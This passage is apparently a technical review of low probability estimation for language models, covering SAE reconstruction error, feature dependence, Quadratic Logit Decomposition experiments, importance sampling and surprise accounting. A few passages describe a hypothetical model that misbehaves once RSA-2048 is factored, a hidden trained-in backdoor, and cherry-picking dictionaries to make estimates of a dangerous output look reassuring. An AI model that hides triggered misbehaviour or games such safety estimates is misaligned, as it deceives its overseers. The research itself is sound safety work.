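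### Structure in the reconstruction error

The variational model described earlier treats an SAE's reconstruction error as independent Gaussian noise. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tested whether the features could predict this error. The SAE had 50,000 features and explained 86.4 per cent of the variance in the activations at layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B.

Claflin then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from the features' strengths. In a version that used at most 250 features at a time, the prediction reduced the error on held-out text by 23.4 per cent, from 0.367 to 0.281, so the error was not independent of the features.

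A linear correction provided 95.5 per cent of the improvement, and the nonlinear correction, which multiplied pairs of strengths, removed only about 1 per cent of the error. The result therefore does not show that most of the lost information involves complicated interactions. If training had found the best possible decoder for the strengths, the error would have been uncorrelated with every strength, and a linear correction based on the same strengths could not have reduced it. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect imperfect training or information that the SAE's own reconstruction did not use.

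Claflin also measured how much the model's predictions changed when activations were replaced with their SAE reconstructions. The change, measured by KL divergence, was about three times as large as for random errors of the same size, and still 2.1 times as large with the correction. An estimator that replaced the reconstruction error with random noise would therefore tend to underestimate its effect on the output.

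### What dependence costs

In ARC's example of 20 features that are each on for 1 input in 100, assuming independence gave an alarm probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If a single cause switches all 20 on and off together, the true probability is 1/100, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³⁸.

The table includes some cases in between. In every row, each feature is on for 1 per cent of inputs, and the middle column gives φ for any pair of features.

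| How the features are related | φ | Probability that all 20 are on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Each is on for 0.5% of inputs in half of all contexts and 1.5% in the rest, independently within a context | 0.0025 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| A rare cause switches on all 20 for 1 input in 40,000; otherwise independent | 0.0025 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A cause present on 2% of inputs switches each on with probability 1/2; otherwise all are off | 0.49 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
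| One cause controls all 20 | 1 | 10⁻² |

The second and third rows have almost the same pairwise correlation, which is close to the average size Levinson measured, but their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10³². A rare event that switches on all the features barely affects any pair's correlation, because each feature is usually on for some other reason. Measuring φ for every pair therefore could not distinguish these two rows.

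The independent estimate can be far too low even when the common cause is imperfect. In the fourth row, the cause switches on each feature only half the time, and the estimate is still too low by a factor of more than 10³¹. If two independent causes each controlled ten of the features, the probability that all twenty are active would be 10⁻⁴. This probability depends on the number of independent causes, which may be much smaller than the number of features.

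The second row is a fairly mild case, and language models probably contain many like it. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's activations grows steadily through a text. If later positions activate more features, position is a common cause of many features' strengths, even when their meanings are unrelated.

### The common-cause objection

A commenter on ARC's post argued that such errors could be common. Suppose a model will misbehave once someone factors RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored, and it runs N checks on the evidence to rule out a trick. A real factorisation would make all N checks succeed, so an estimator that treats them as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with N. If each check succeeds for 1 input in 100, always because of the same cause, the factor is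 100ᴺ⁻¹.

The commenter pointed out that the pattern in this unusual example is common. Networks often infer something from several of its effects. Those effects are useful evidence because they share a cause, so the features that a network combines are especially likely to be dependent.

The commenter also gave an example of the opposite error. A model might invent fake weapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never give real ones. An estimator that treats "gives instructions" and "the instructions are real" as independent would predict a risk that doesn't exist.

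The post's author agreed with the objection and thought it not very likely that everything would work out as hoped, but did not consider the problem fatal and was open to learning some of the necessary information from data. In another reply, the author explained that an estimator does not need to track every correlation. Training gives some correlations particular values because they are useful, while others are more or less accidental. The author hoped to track the useful ones and treat the rest as random, using an amount of compute comparable to that used to train the model.

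This would handle the RSA example if the estimator could detect that training had made the checks respond to a common cause. It does not help if the estimator takes a finished dictionary and multiplies the features' probabilities. The objection is therefore stronger against using independent features as a final model than against assuming independence by default and letting the estimator revise that assumption.

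### The case for neurons

If learned features are also dependent, neurons may seem more attractive. They are part of the network, so using them leaves no reconstruction error and requires no extra training, and they do not change when a researcher trains another SAE. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual objection to neurons, which is that a network spreads information over too many of them for them to be useful units.

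They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. The main task was subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The parents", the language model should prefer "are" to "is". They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of training examples for each kind. One sentence in each pair had a singular subject and the other had a plural subject. The researchers tested the resulting circuits on 40 further pairs.

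To test a circuit, they replaced every component outside it with that component's average value and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone preserves this preference, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component replaced by its average. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit's components with their averages and keeping the rest. A complete circuit scores 0 on this test because the rest of the model can no longer do the task.

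Arora and colleagues made two choices that affected the comparison with SAEs. First, they used the neurons' own values, whereas earlier researchers had often used an MLP layer's outputs after a matrix had mixed the neurons together. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they scored each component's importance with RelP, which uses linear approximations of the model's nonlinear operations. With the common method, integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the gap with SAEs from Llama Scope, a published collection whose dictionaries had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions.

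The neuron result also held when the researchers chose components without using matched pairs of sentences, and further tests on two Gemma models supported it. This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units for explaining behaviour, but it does not show that they are independent.

In the matched-pair experiments, a neuron's score was its change between the singular and plural sentences, multiplied by an estimate of its effect on the verb. A neuron that did not change scored zero, so the selected neurons all responded to whether the subject was singular or plural. Suppose 200 such neurons each added 1 to the model's preference for a plural verb when the subject was plural, and subtracted 1 when it was singular. If singular and plural subjects were equally common, the total would be 200 half the time. A product model, which treats the neurons as independent, would give that total a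 probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

The same argument applies to the SAE circuits, since the researchers selected their features in the same way. Faithfulness also measures an average effect on the output, while a product model can preserve every neuron's average and still be badly wrong about how the neurons vary together. But in a small circuit, an estimator could track all the covariances instead of assuming that they are zero, since two hundred neurons form only 19,900 pairs.

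### Which dependence a dictionary removes

The earlier double sum over features j and k gives the covariance of two neurons. Its terms with j = k come from single features that feed both neurons. An independent-feature model can represent these terms exactly, along with the non-Gaussian effects that a covariance misses, so it could account for tail dependence between neurons to the extent that shared features cause it. The terms with j ≠ k come from relationships between different features, and the model sets them to zero. A dictionary of 20,480 features has 20,480 terms of the first kind and about 419 million of the second.

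A better choice of features can remove some of these relationships. Absorption can turn an implication into a less harmful exclusion, and grouping colours into one variable removes the exclusions between them. Common causes in the data or in the network's computation remain unless the estimator represents them explicitly.

Separate dictionaries for each layer also miss relationships between layers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* found "say-a-verb" features that several layers shared. In an extreme example from ARC, one layer passes on its input x together with h(x), a complicated function that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The next layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But an estimator that doesn't account for how h(x) depends on x treats the two values as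 independent, and estimates that the output is 1 with probability one half.

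## What did the experiments on small language models show about the choice?

The experiments do not show whether an estimator should treat neurons or learned features as independent, because Wu and Hilton tested neither. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits a language model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats those parts as independent. QLD beat simple baselines but usually lost to methods that search for inputs leading to a rare output. More samples did not close the gap, which suggests that the two parts, though uncorrelated, are dependent.

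### The task

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained to predict the next token in web text and computer code. Each had activation vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For any input, each model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The task was to estimate the probability that a random input makes the model output a chosen target token.

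The inputs came from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, English words in random order, and Python code fragments ending in a colon. In every distribution, each token was independent of the others. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions, then tested them unchanged on the other four. The results were similar on both sets.

The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. The targets were 256 tokens chosen at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For hexadecimal strings, only 159 tokens qualified in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer model, so all of them served as targets. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would turn up only about four times in 2³² inputs, so the "true" values at the bottom of the range are uncertain by about half. Each method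 was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would produce even the most likely targets less than once each on average.

### Scoring the estimates

Squared error would be a poor measure here, because a few relatively common tokens would dominate it. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

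loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.40 |
| 100 times too high | 3.62 |
| 10 times too low | 6.70 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |

The loss penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, and an estimate of zero has infinite loss. Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton converted each raw estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss. To prevent overfitting, they scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens.

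If a method's estimates were all 100 times too low, this adjustment would correct them without lowering the method's score. The scores therefore mainly measure how well a method distinguishes rarer targets from more common ones. They do not show that its raw estimates would be accurate for a model whose true probabilities nobody had measured.

### How Quadratic Logit Decomposition works

QLD works with the activation vector v that the model produces just before its last step, a linear map called the unembedding that turns v into logits. It has four stages:

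1. Run the model on n random inputs and record v for each.
2. Whiten the vectors. If μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and compute u = A⁻¹(v − μ). The coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Choose a direction d of length 1, and split each u into the part along it, a = (d·u)d, and the rest, b = u − a.
4. Combine the a from every sample with the b from every sample to make n² synthetic vectors. The estimate is the fraction of these for which the target token has the highest logit.

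In whitened space, perpendicular directions are always uncorrelated, so a and b are uncorrelated for any choice of d. Only the fourth stage presumes independence, by assuming that any a can occur with any b.

For example, suppose there are four samples, a and b are single numbers, and the model outputs the target token when a + b exceeds 3.5.

| Sample | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
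| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Both parts have mean zero and the same variance, and their covariance is zero. None of the four samples exceeds 3.5, so ordinary sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But one of the 16 combinations does exceed it (a = 2 from sample 1 and b = 2 from sample 2), so QLD's estimate is 1/16. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the network can produce those two values together. If the four samples are the only possibilities, the true probability is zero, and QLD's estimate is wrong for the same reason as the product model's estimate for the sum and difference of two coins.

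With 65,536 samples there are 2³² synthetic vectors, as many as the inputs used to find the true probabilities. For any fixed b, the lengths of a for which the target wins form a single interval, so QLD can sort the values of a and look up how many fall inside it instead of checking each vector individually. Almost all the computation goes into running the model.

### Choosing the direction

Wu and Hilton considered three directions for d. The acceptance region, which helps describe them, is the set of whitened activations for which the model outputs the target token.

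- The target's column of the unembedding matrix, converted to whitened coordinates. Moving in this direction raises the target's own logit fastest.
- The average position of a standard Gaussian vector, given that it lies in the acceptance region.
- The direction of the shortest vector in the acceptance region.

They chose the shortest accepting vector after some initial experiments, for which they give no figures. There is also a theoretical reason: if whitened activations were Gaussian, shorter vectors would be more probable, so this would be the most probable activation that produces the target. The choice also takes the other tokens into account. Moving along the target's unembedding column might raise another token's logit faster than the target's, and the model would then still not output the target.

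The acceptance region is the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces, one for each token that the target must beat. To approximate the region's shortest vector, the algorithm starts at the origin and repeatedly picks a half-space that does not contain the current point, then moves to the nearest point that is in it. Whenever the current point is in all the half-spaces, the algorithm shrinks the vector by 1 per cent and continues.

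### Why both parts must contribute

Dependence between a and b biases the estimate. Even when they are independent, QLD gains nothing from recombining them if only one affects the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this by taking a and b to be independent standard Gaussian numbers. The table shows roughly how many samples QLD needs before it regularly finds a success, where p is the true probability.

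| Condition for the target to win | Samples needed | Samples needed at p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| a > 10 | p⁻¹ | 1,000,000,000 |
| a + 2b > 10√5 | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |
| a + b > 10√2 | p^(−1/2) | 32,000 |

A rough calculation explains these exponents. The largest of n standard Gaussian values is about √(2 ln n). QLD can pair the largest a with the largest b, so a weighted sum αa + βb with α² + β² = 1 can reach about (α + β)√(2 ln n). The sum exceeds a threshold of about √(2 ln(1/p)) with probability p. Setting the largest reachable sum equal to this threshold gives n ≈ p^(−1/(α + β)²). Here (α + β)² is 1 when only a contributes and 2 when a and b contribute equally.

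In the experiments, b had 511 dimensions and a had one, so for most directions b would have nearly all the influence. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for an unusually important direction. The shortest accepting vector, however, can leave b with too little influence. If the target had only one serious rival, a single flat surface would bound the acceptance region, and the shortest accepting vector would be perpendicular to that surface. The outcome would then depend only on a, and QLD would give exactly the same estimate as ordinary sampling.

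With many rivals, the region is still convex, so every point in it lies at least as far along d as the shortest accepting vector. QLD therefore returns zero unless at least one sample lies that far along d. Any gain over sampling must come from the other condition, that b does not let a rival win.

For example, suppose that a is large enough on 1 input in 1,000, and that b keeps the rivals below the target on 1 input in 1,000. If these conditions are independent, the target's probability is 10⁻⁶. A set of 5,000 samples would contain about five suitable values of a and five of b. Pairing every a with every b would then give about 25 successes in 25 million pairs, which is the correct estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about a million inputs to find one success. But if the same inputs satisfy both conditions, the true probability is 10⁻³ and QLD's estimate is 1,000 times too low. If a rival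 beats the target on every input where a is large enough, the true probability is zero.

### The competing methods

Wu and Hilton compared QLD with two simple baselines. The first uses the best possible constant as its estimate for every target token. It represents ordinary sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target and so could not distinguish between them. The second, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each sampled input. It models this shortfall as Gaussian and extrapolates to the probability that it reaches zero.

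The other two methods use importance sampling. They favour inputs likely to produce the target, then correct for this by weighting each success by its input's original probability divided by its new one. For example, if a method makes an input 1,000 times more likely, a success on that input counts as 1/1,000. This correction removes the bias from the average, but the method still has to find inputs that produce the target.

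Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit on average, gives more probability to tokens that raise it more, and repeats with the new distribution. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) samples entire inputs, favouring those that give the target a higher logit. It does this by a random walk that changes one token at a time, accepting or rejecting each proposed change. Because it weights entire inputs, it can exploit combinations of tokens, for example when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match.

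The nominal budgets were similar, but the importance samplers had the advantage of more computation. They calculated gradients, and MHIS ran the model about 50 per cent more often because it discarded its early samples. Both also needed new samples for each target token, while QLD reused one set of 65,536 activations for all 256 targets, so over the full set the importance samplers ran the model at least 256 times as often as QLD.

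### Results

The table gives each method's average loss over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

At every model size, QLD did better on average than both baselines and worse than both importance samplers. Its advantage over the constant baseline shrank from 0.80 in the one-layer model to 0.46 in the four-layer model. ITGIS also got worse as model size increased, and MHIS overtook it. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens.

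None of the methods was very accurate. Wu and Hilton also reported squared errors in the logarithm of the probability, which gave the same overall ranking. By this measure, even after the fitted adjustment, estimates for the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 14 for the constant, 9 for QLD and 5 for MHIS.

The averages hide large differences between input distributions. For the four-layer model, the losses were as follows.

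| Inputs | Constant | Gaussian | QLD | Better importance sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal strings | 2.48 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.08 |
| Capitalised words from Python code | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Python tokens ending with a colon | 2.93 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 1.17 |
| Python tokens starting with "if" | 2.65 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 0.93 |
| Someone screaming in capital letters | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.41 | 1.30 |
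| English words | 2.70 | 2.74 | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Spanish words | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| A pattern like "A for American R for Return" | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.39 | 0.55 |

QLD was fairly informative about rare outputs for English, Spanish and "if" inputs. For hexadecimal strings, capitalised words and the repeated pattern, it barely improved on the constant and did worse than the Gaussian baseline. Across the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, it beat both importance samplers only once, on Spanish words in the one-layer model.

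### Why more samples did not fix it

QLD's error has two possible sources. The number of samples, n, may be too small, so that few or none of the synthetic vectors produce the target, especially if one part contributes much more than the other. The independence assumption may also be wrong. Increasing n can separate the two, because it reduces sampling error but not the error from a false independence assumption.

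Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples than the standard budget. Its loss fell, then levelled off above that of the importance samplers. They concluded that a poor independence assumption was limiting the method. This is the most relevant result for the choice of variables, though they do not say how many samples they used or what loss QLD reached.

As n grows, QLD's estimate approaches the probability that the target would win if a and b were drawn independently. Splitting u into two parts loses no information, so any remaining difference from the true probability must come from dependence between the parts. Errors in the measured "true" values can't explain why QLD did worse than the importance samplers, since all the methods were compared with the same values. If Wu and Hilton applied the usual fit, it would have corrected a bias that was the same for every token, so the dependence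 must have distorted the estimates for some targets much more than for others.

The independence assumption was also fairly mild. QLD keeps the relationships among the 511 dimensions of b exactly as they occur in the samples. It assumes independence only between b and a single other direction, after removing every correlation between them. Treating all 512 whitened coordinates as independent of each other would have been a much stronger assumption.

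### What the Darmois–Skitovich theorem suggests

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem gives a reason to expect this dependence, although Wu and Hilton do not make the argument and their experiments did not test it. Suppose the final activations follow the linear feature model, with independent, non-Gaussian strengths sⱼ. Whitening changes each feature's direction from vⱼ to wⱼ = A⁻¹vⱼ, so

u = Σⱼ (sⱼ − E[sⱼ])wⱼ

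The coordinate of u along d is a weighted sum of the strengths, in which feature j has weight wⱼ·d. Its coordinate along any perpendicular direction e is another such sum, with weights wⱼ·e. By the theorem, these two coordinates can be independent only if no feature appears in both sums. This applies to every e perpendicular to d, so a and b can be independent only if every feature lies either exactly along d or exactly at right angles to it.

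The choice of d doesn't ensure that the features line up in this way, and the shortest accepting vector will often combine several of them. For example, suppose that two independent features X and Y, with equal variance and perpendicular whitened directions, favour the target equally. If the target wins whenever X + Y is large enough, the shortest accepting vector points halfway between them. Then a contains X + Y and b contains X − Y, which are dependent just as they were for the two coins. This dependence doesn't affect the estimate while a alone decides the outcome, but it does once a rival's logit depends on X − Y, because the estimate then needs the joint distribution that QLD gets wrong. Choosing d along X would have made the two parts independent.

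This argument shows that dependence is likely, but not how large it is or how much of QLD's error it explains. The features may also depend on each other, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. Normalisation could also make a and b dependent, even without superposition. Transformers usually normalise the activation vector just before unembedding, which keeps its length roughly fixed, so a large component in one direction limits the size of the others.

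### Why the study does not rank neurons and features

The experiments treated neither neurons nor SAE features as the independent variables. QLD splits activations from the end of the residual stream, where no activation function acts on the individual coordinates, so these coordinates are not neurons. Wu and Hilton did not train an SAE on these activations either. The choice of whitened coordinates also doesn't affect QLD's estimate. Many matrices A satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, but they differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whitened space, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

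The results therefore give no evidence on whether neurons would have done better or worse than features. They do count against removing the correlations from a layer's activations and treating what remains as independent, which was not accurate enough for rare outputs in these models, even with just two parts.

The setting was also narrow, because the experiments concerned single output tokens. A developer could simply block an unwanted token, whereas dangerous behaviour would probably involve long outputs or sequences of actions. The input tokens were restricted to being independent mostly to suit the importance samplers. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the study, says that QLD and the Gaussian baseline could be applied to other input distributions without changes. It adds that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS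 and MHIS, so QLD's disadvantage could be larger than these experiments suggest.

### Other estimators in Wu's thesis

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, includes the same experiments and describes several alternatives. It defines a deduction-projection estimator as one that alternates between exact calculations and approximations, replacing the result of each exact step with the closest member of a simpler family. In covariance propagation, for example, the simpler family is the Gaussian distributions. Wu calls QLD a hybrid because it learns the distribution of the final activations from samples instead of calculating it layer by layer from the weights.

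Early in the project, Wu tried estimators based on covariance propagation, but they performed poorly, though Wu gives no figures. The true activations were highly non-Gaussian, especially when the input distribution had few possible values. Cumulant propagation, by contrast, succeeded in wide random networks. Wu suggests that richer families of distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians or sums of independent one-dimensional features, might do better. Wu does not test independent features on language models in the thesis.

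Wu also tried to improve QLD by treating one of its two parts as Gaussian. This avoids estimates of zero when every synthetic vector is far from the acceptance region, but it did worse than the standard version. QLD could also be extended by splitting the whitened space into k parts instead of two. This would turn n samples into nᵏ synthetic ones and let the estimator reach much smaller probabilities, but it would require all k parts to be independent, and the sorting shortcut would no longer work in the same way. QLD's main problem was already dependence between its two parts, so adding more parts could easily make the estimates worse.

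The thesis reports a more successful estimator for a much simpler problem. Wu studied recurrent networks with fewer than 100 parameters. Each network read four to eight random Gaussian numbers, one at a time, and had to identify the position of the second largest. The estimator, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning, predicts how often the network is right.

The estimator represents the inputs as a collection of Gaussian pieces. At each ReLU, it splits every piece into inputs that switch the neuron on and inputs that leave it off. The network is linear within each resulting piece, and the estimator approximates the inputs there with a new Gaussian. To stop the number of pieces from doubling at every ReLU, it keeps only the 10,000 most probable. Each piece has its own full covariance matrix, and the division into pieces records which neurons are on together, so the method does not need to treat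 neurons as independent.

The estimates were consistently too low by many percentage points, but adjusting the weights to increase the estimated accuracy usually raised the true accuracy above what standard training had achieved. A sampling-based objective designed for the same purpose usually did better. An estimator can therefore be useful for training even when its absolute predictions are poor, but these results concern average accuracy, not rare outputs. Discarding the least probable pieces could also discard the rare event.

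Wu calls QLD's success unimpressive because the baselines it beat were weak. The thesis leaves open whether any deduction-projection estimator for transformers can estimate the probabilities of rare outputs better than sampling-based methods.

### Estimating rare outputs by sampling in 2026

Two methods published in 2026 also use importance sampling, but they fix the prompt and let the model choose its tokens at random, as deployed chatbots usually do. Wu and Hilton instead varied the prompt and always took the model's top-scoring token.

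Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular query. They create unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful responses more often, sample from those, and correct for the difference between the models. On tests of misuse and misalignment, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In one example, it estimated a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful responses.

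In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted transition path sampling, a technique from physics. They studied how often a model with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They scored the difficulty of each 100-token continuation of a fixed prompt with a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

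The method starts with one continuation, cuts it at some point and has the model rewrite the rest. The method then accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours difficult text. Repeating this many times gives a large sample of difficult continuations. The researchers did this with preferences of several strengths, some for easy text and some for difficult text, and combined the results, correcting for each preference.

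The researchers compared their method with ordinary sampling, using about the same number of generated tokens for each, roughly 400 million. Their method estimated the frequency of outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could detect. The estimates for the rarest outcomes were less reliable, and some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs. The scores were strongly non-Gaussian, so extrapolating from their mean and variance would have been unreliable.

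The approach works best when some outputs are closer than others to the event of interest. For example, reading difficulty varies smoothly, so the sampler can move towards harder text in small steps. Dorman and colleagues note that if nearly all outputs lack a property entirely, someone would first have to construct a smoother substitute that correlates with it.

Neither method assumes independence among a network's internal activations, so neither provides evidence about neurons or features. They do raise the standard for estimators that rely on such assumptions. Those estimators would have their clearest advantage when the inputs that produce an output are too hard to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, so importance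 sampling would return zero. But treating the 256 output bits as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

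## Can an estimator avoid committing to one basis, and how could the choice be tested?

An estimator does not have to commit permanently to one basis. It can start from neurons and correct them with a dictionary, score competing dictionaries by how well they explain the network, use features for only part of the network, or model all the layers together. Each approach has a serious weakness when the outputs are rare, and existing evidence does not show which works best. Comparing them directly on a small network would take fairly little compute.

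### A dictionary as an argument

A heuristic estimator takes arguments as well as the quantity to estimate, so it could assume independent neurons by default and take a dictionary as an argument about how the neurons are related. Christiano and colleagues quote a rule of Terence Tao's that suggests how to combine the two. Under this rule, if events have one obvious source of correlation and there is no reason to suspect others, we treat them as independent given that source.

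In the earlier example with three features in two neurons, suppose the estimator is given an argument about only feature 2. It splits the inputs into those where feature 2 is on and those where it is off, and treats the neurons as independent within each group.

| Event | Truth | No argument | Feature 2 pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < −0.4 and x₂ > 0.8 (feature 2 alone) | 0.0098 | 0.000195 | 0.0098 |
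| x₁ < −0.4 and x₂ < −0.8 (feature 3 alone) | 0.0098 | 0.000195 | 0.000098 |

The argument fully corrects the first estimate but makes the second 100 times too low instead of 50. About half of the inputs that push x₁ below −0.4 do so because of feature 2, and the estimator now takes into account that those inputs cannot also push x₂ below −0.8. It still doesn't take feature 3 into account. If feature 3 triggered a dangerous output, someone who wanted a reassuring estimate could point out feature 2 and leave out feature 3.

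Christiano and colleagues call this cherry-picking and show that it can make an estimate badly wrong even when every argument is valid. Suppose we are estimating a sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern, and each argument gives the value of one term. The true sum is usually within 200 of zero, but someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 5,000.

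Letting an opponent reply doesn't solve the problem. In a finite version of another example from Christiano and colleagues, each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is zero. One debater reveals only 2s and the other only −1s. After 1,000 turns each, the estimate is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, although the true sum is usually within 300 of zero. The first debater wins because each 2 moves the estimate twice as far as each −1. Their paper also gives a case where proven upper and lower limits on the answer don't help, because selected arguments can keep pushing the estimate from one limit to the other.

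A researcher can select from many dictionaries by varying the size, the sparsity penalty and the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found that changing the starting weights alone can change many of the features. Suppose, as an invented example, that estimates of a rare output from different dictionaries typically vary by a factor of 10 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The lowest of 100 such estimates would be about 1/300 of the median.

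Christiano and colleagues say a robust estimate would have to account for how someone chose the arguments, which their framework does not do. They suspect the worst failures affect only badly behaved quantities, but say that similar failures for ordinary quantities would call the whole project into question.

A researcher can at least fix the training procedure before seeing any estimates and report every run. This prevents deliberate selection but doesn't determine how to combine the runs. When arguments are lists of covariances to track, the estimator can merge the lists and count each pair once. But dictionaries from two runs might contain slightly different versions of the same feature, and a model that included both would count its effect twice.

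### Surprise accounting

A standard that does not refer to the desired answer would leave less room for cherry-picking. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes one, which adds two quantities measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprise of an explanation is the information needed to specify its free choices. ARC compares the explanation's surprise to the length of a proof, and the event's surprise given the explanation to the tightness of the bound proved. The sum of the two also resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for having more parameters.

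ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that looks random but returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

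With the last step, the explanation shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, so an OR of the two must be TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the final explanation depends on it. A method that built a dictionary one feature at a time, keeping a feature only if it clearly reduced the total on its own, could miss features that are useful only in combination.

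The same accounting could compare dictionaries. In the invented example below, a network produces a certain output on 100 of a million inputs, and three models each predict the probability of that output.

| Model | Predicted probability | Bits to state it | Bits left in the outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent neurons | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 2,658 | 2,658 |
| Small dictionary | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 1,501 | 1,901 |
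| Large dictionary | 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 1,473 | 3,473 |

The small dictionary scores better even though its prediction is half the true frequency, because the large one takes 1,600 more bits to describe and saves only 28. Real dictionaries take far more bits. The largest that Bricken and colleagues trained has 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, or about 67 million numbers. At 8 bits each, that is more than 500 million bits, so it could save more bits than it uses only by explaining a great deal besides one output.

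However, the score is almost unaffected by errors on the outputs that matter most for low probability estimation. Suppose the true probability is one in a billion and assuming independent neurons gives an estimate of 10⁻²⁰. Over a million inputs, replacing that estimate with the correct one would save about 0.035 bits on average. A correction that took even one bit to state would therefore not improve the score, although the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹¹. Two dictionaries could also have the same total surprise but lead to completely different estimates for the rare output, which would make cherry-picking possible again.

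ARC envisages a general explanation with adjustable parameters, perhaps similar to an SAE, and would adjust them to minimise total surprise while the network is training. It wants the explanation to account for how training shaped the network, including any hidden backdoor. If someone deliberately trained a rare behaviour into the network, the training process might contain more evidence of it than a million ordinary outputs.

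### A structured part and a random part

Wu and colleagues suggest a way to extend their work on random networks to partly trained ones. An estimator would treat the weights as the sum of a structured component, selected to give the network low loss, and a random component. They do not mention features, but features are a natural way to describe the effects of the structured component, while something like cumulant propagation could handle the random component.

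The split works in the earlier example of 256 neurons that carry one faint feature. There, assuming either independent neurons or a Gaussian with the correct covariance gave far too low a probability that a later neuron's sum exceeds 5. Suppose instead that the estimator explicitly describes only this feature's direction, without a complete dictionary, and treats everything else as independent noise. The sum then exceeds 5 with probability 0.9987 on the 1 per cent of inputs where the feature is on, and 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the rest, which gives the correct overall probability of 0.010.

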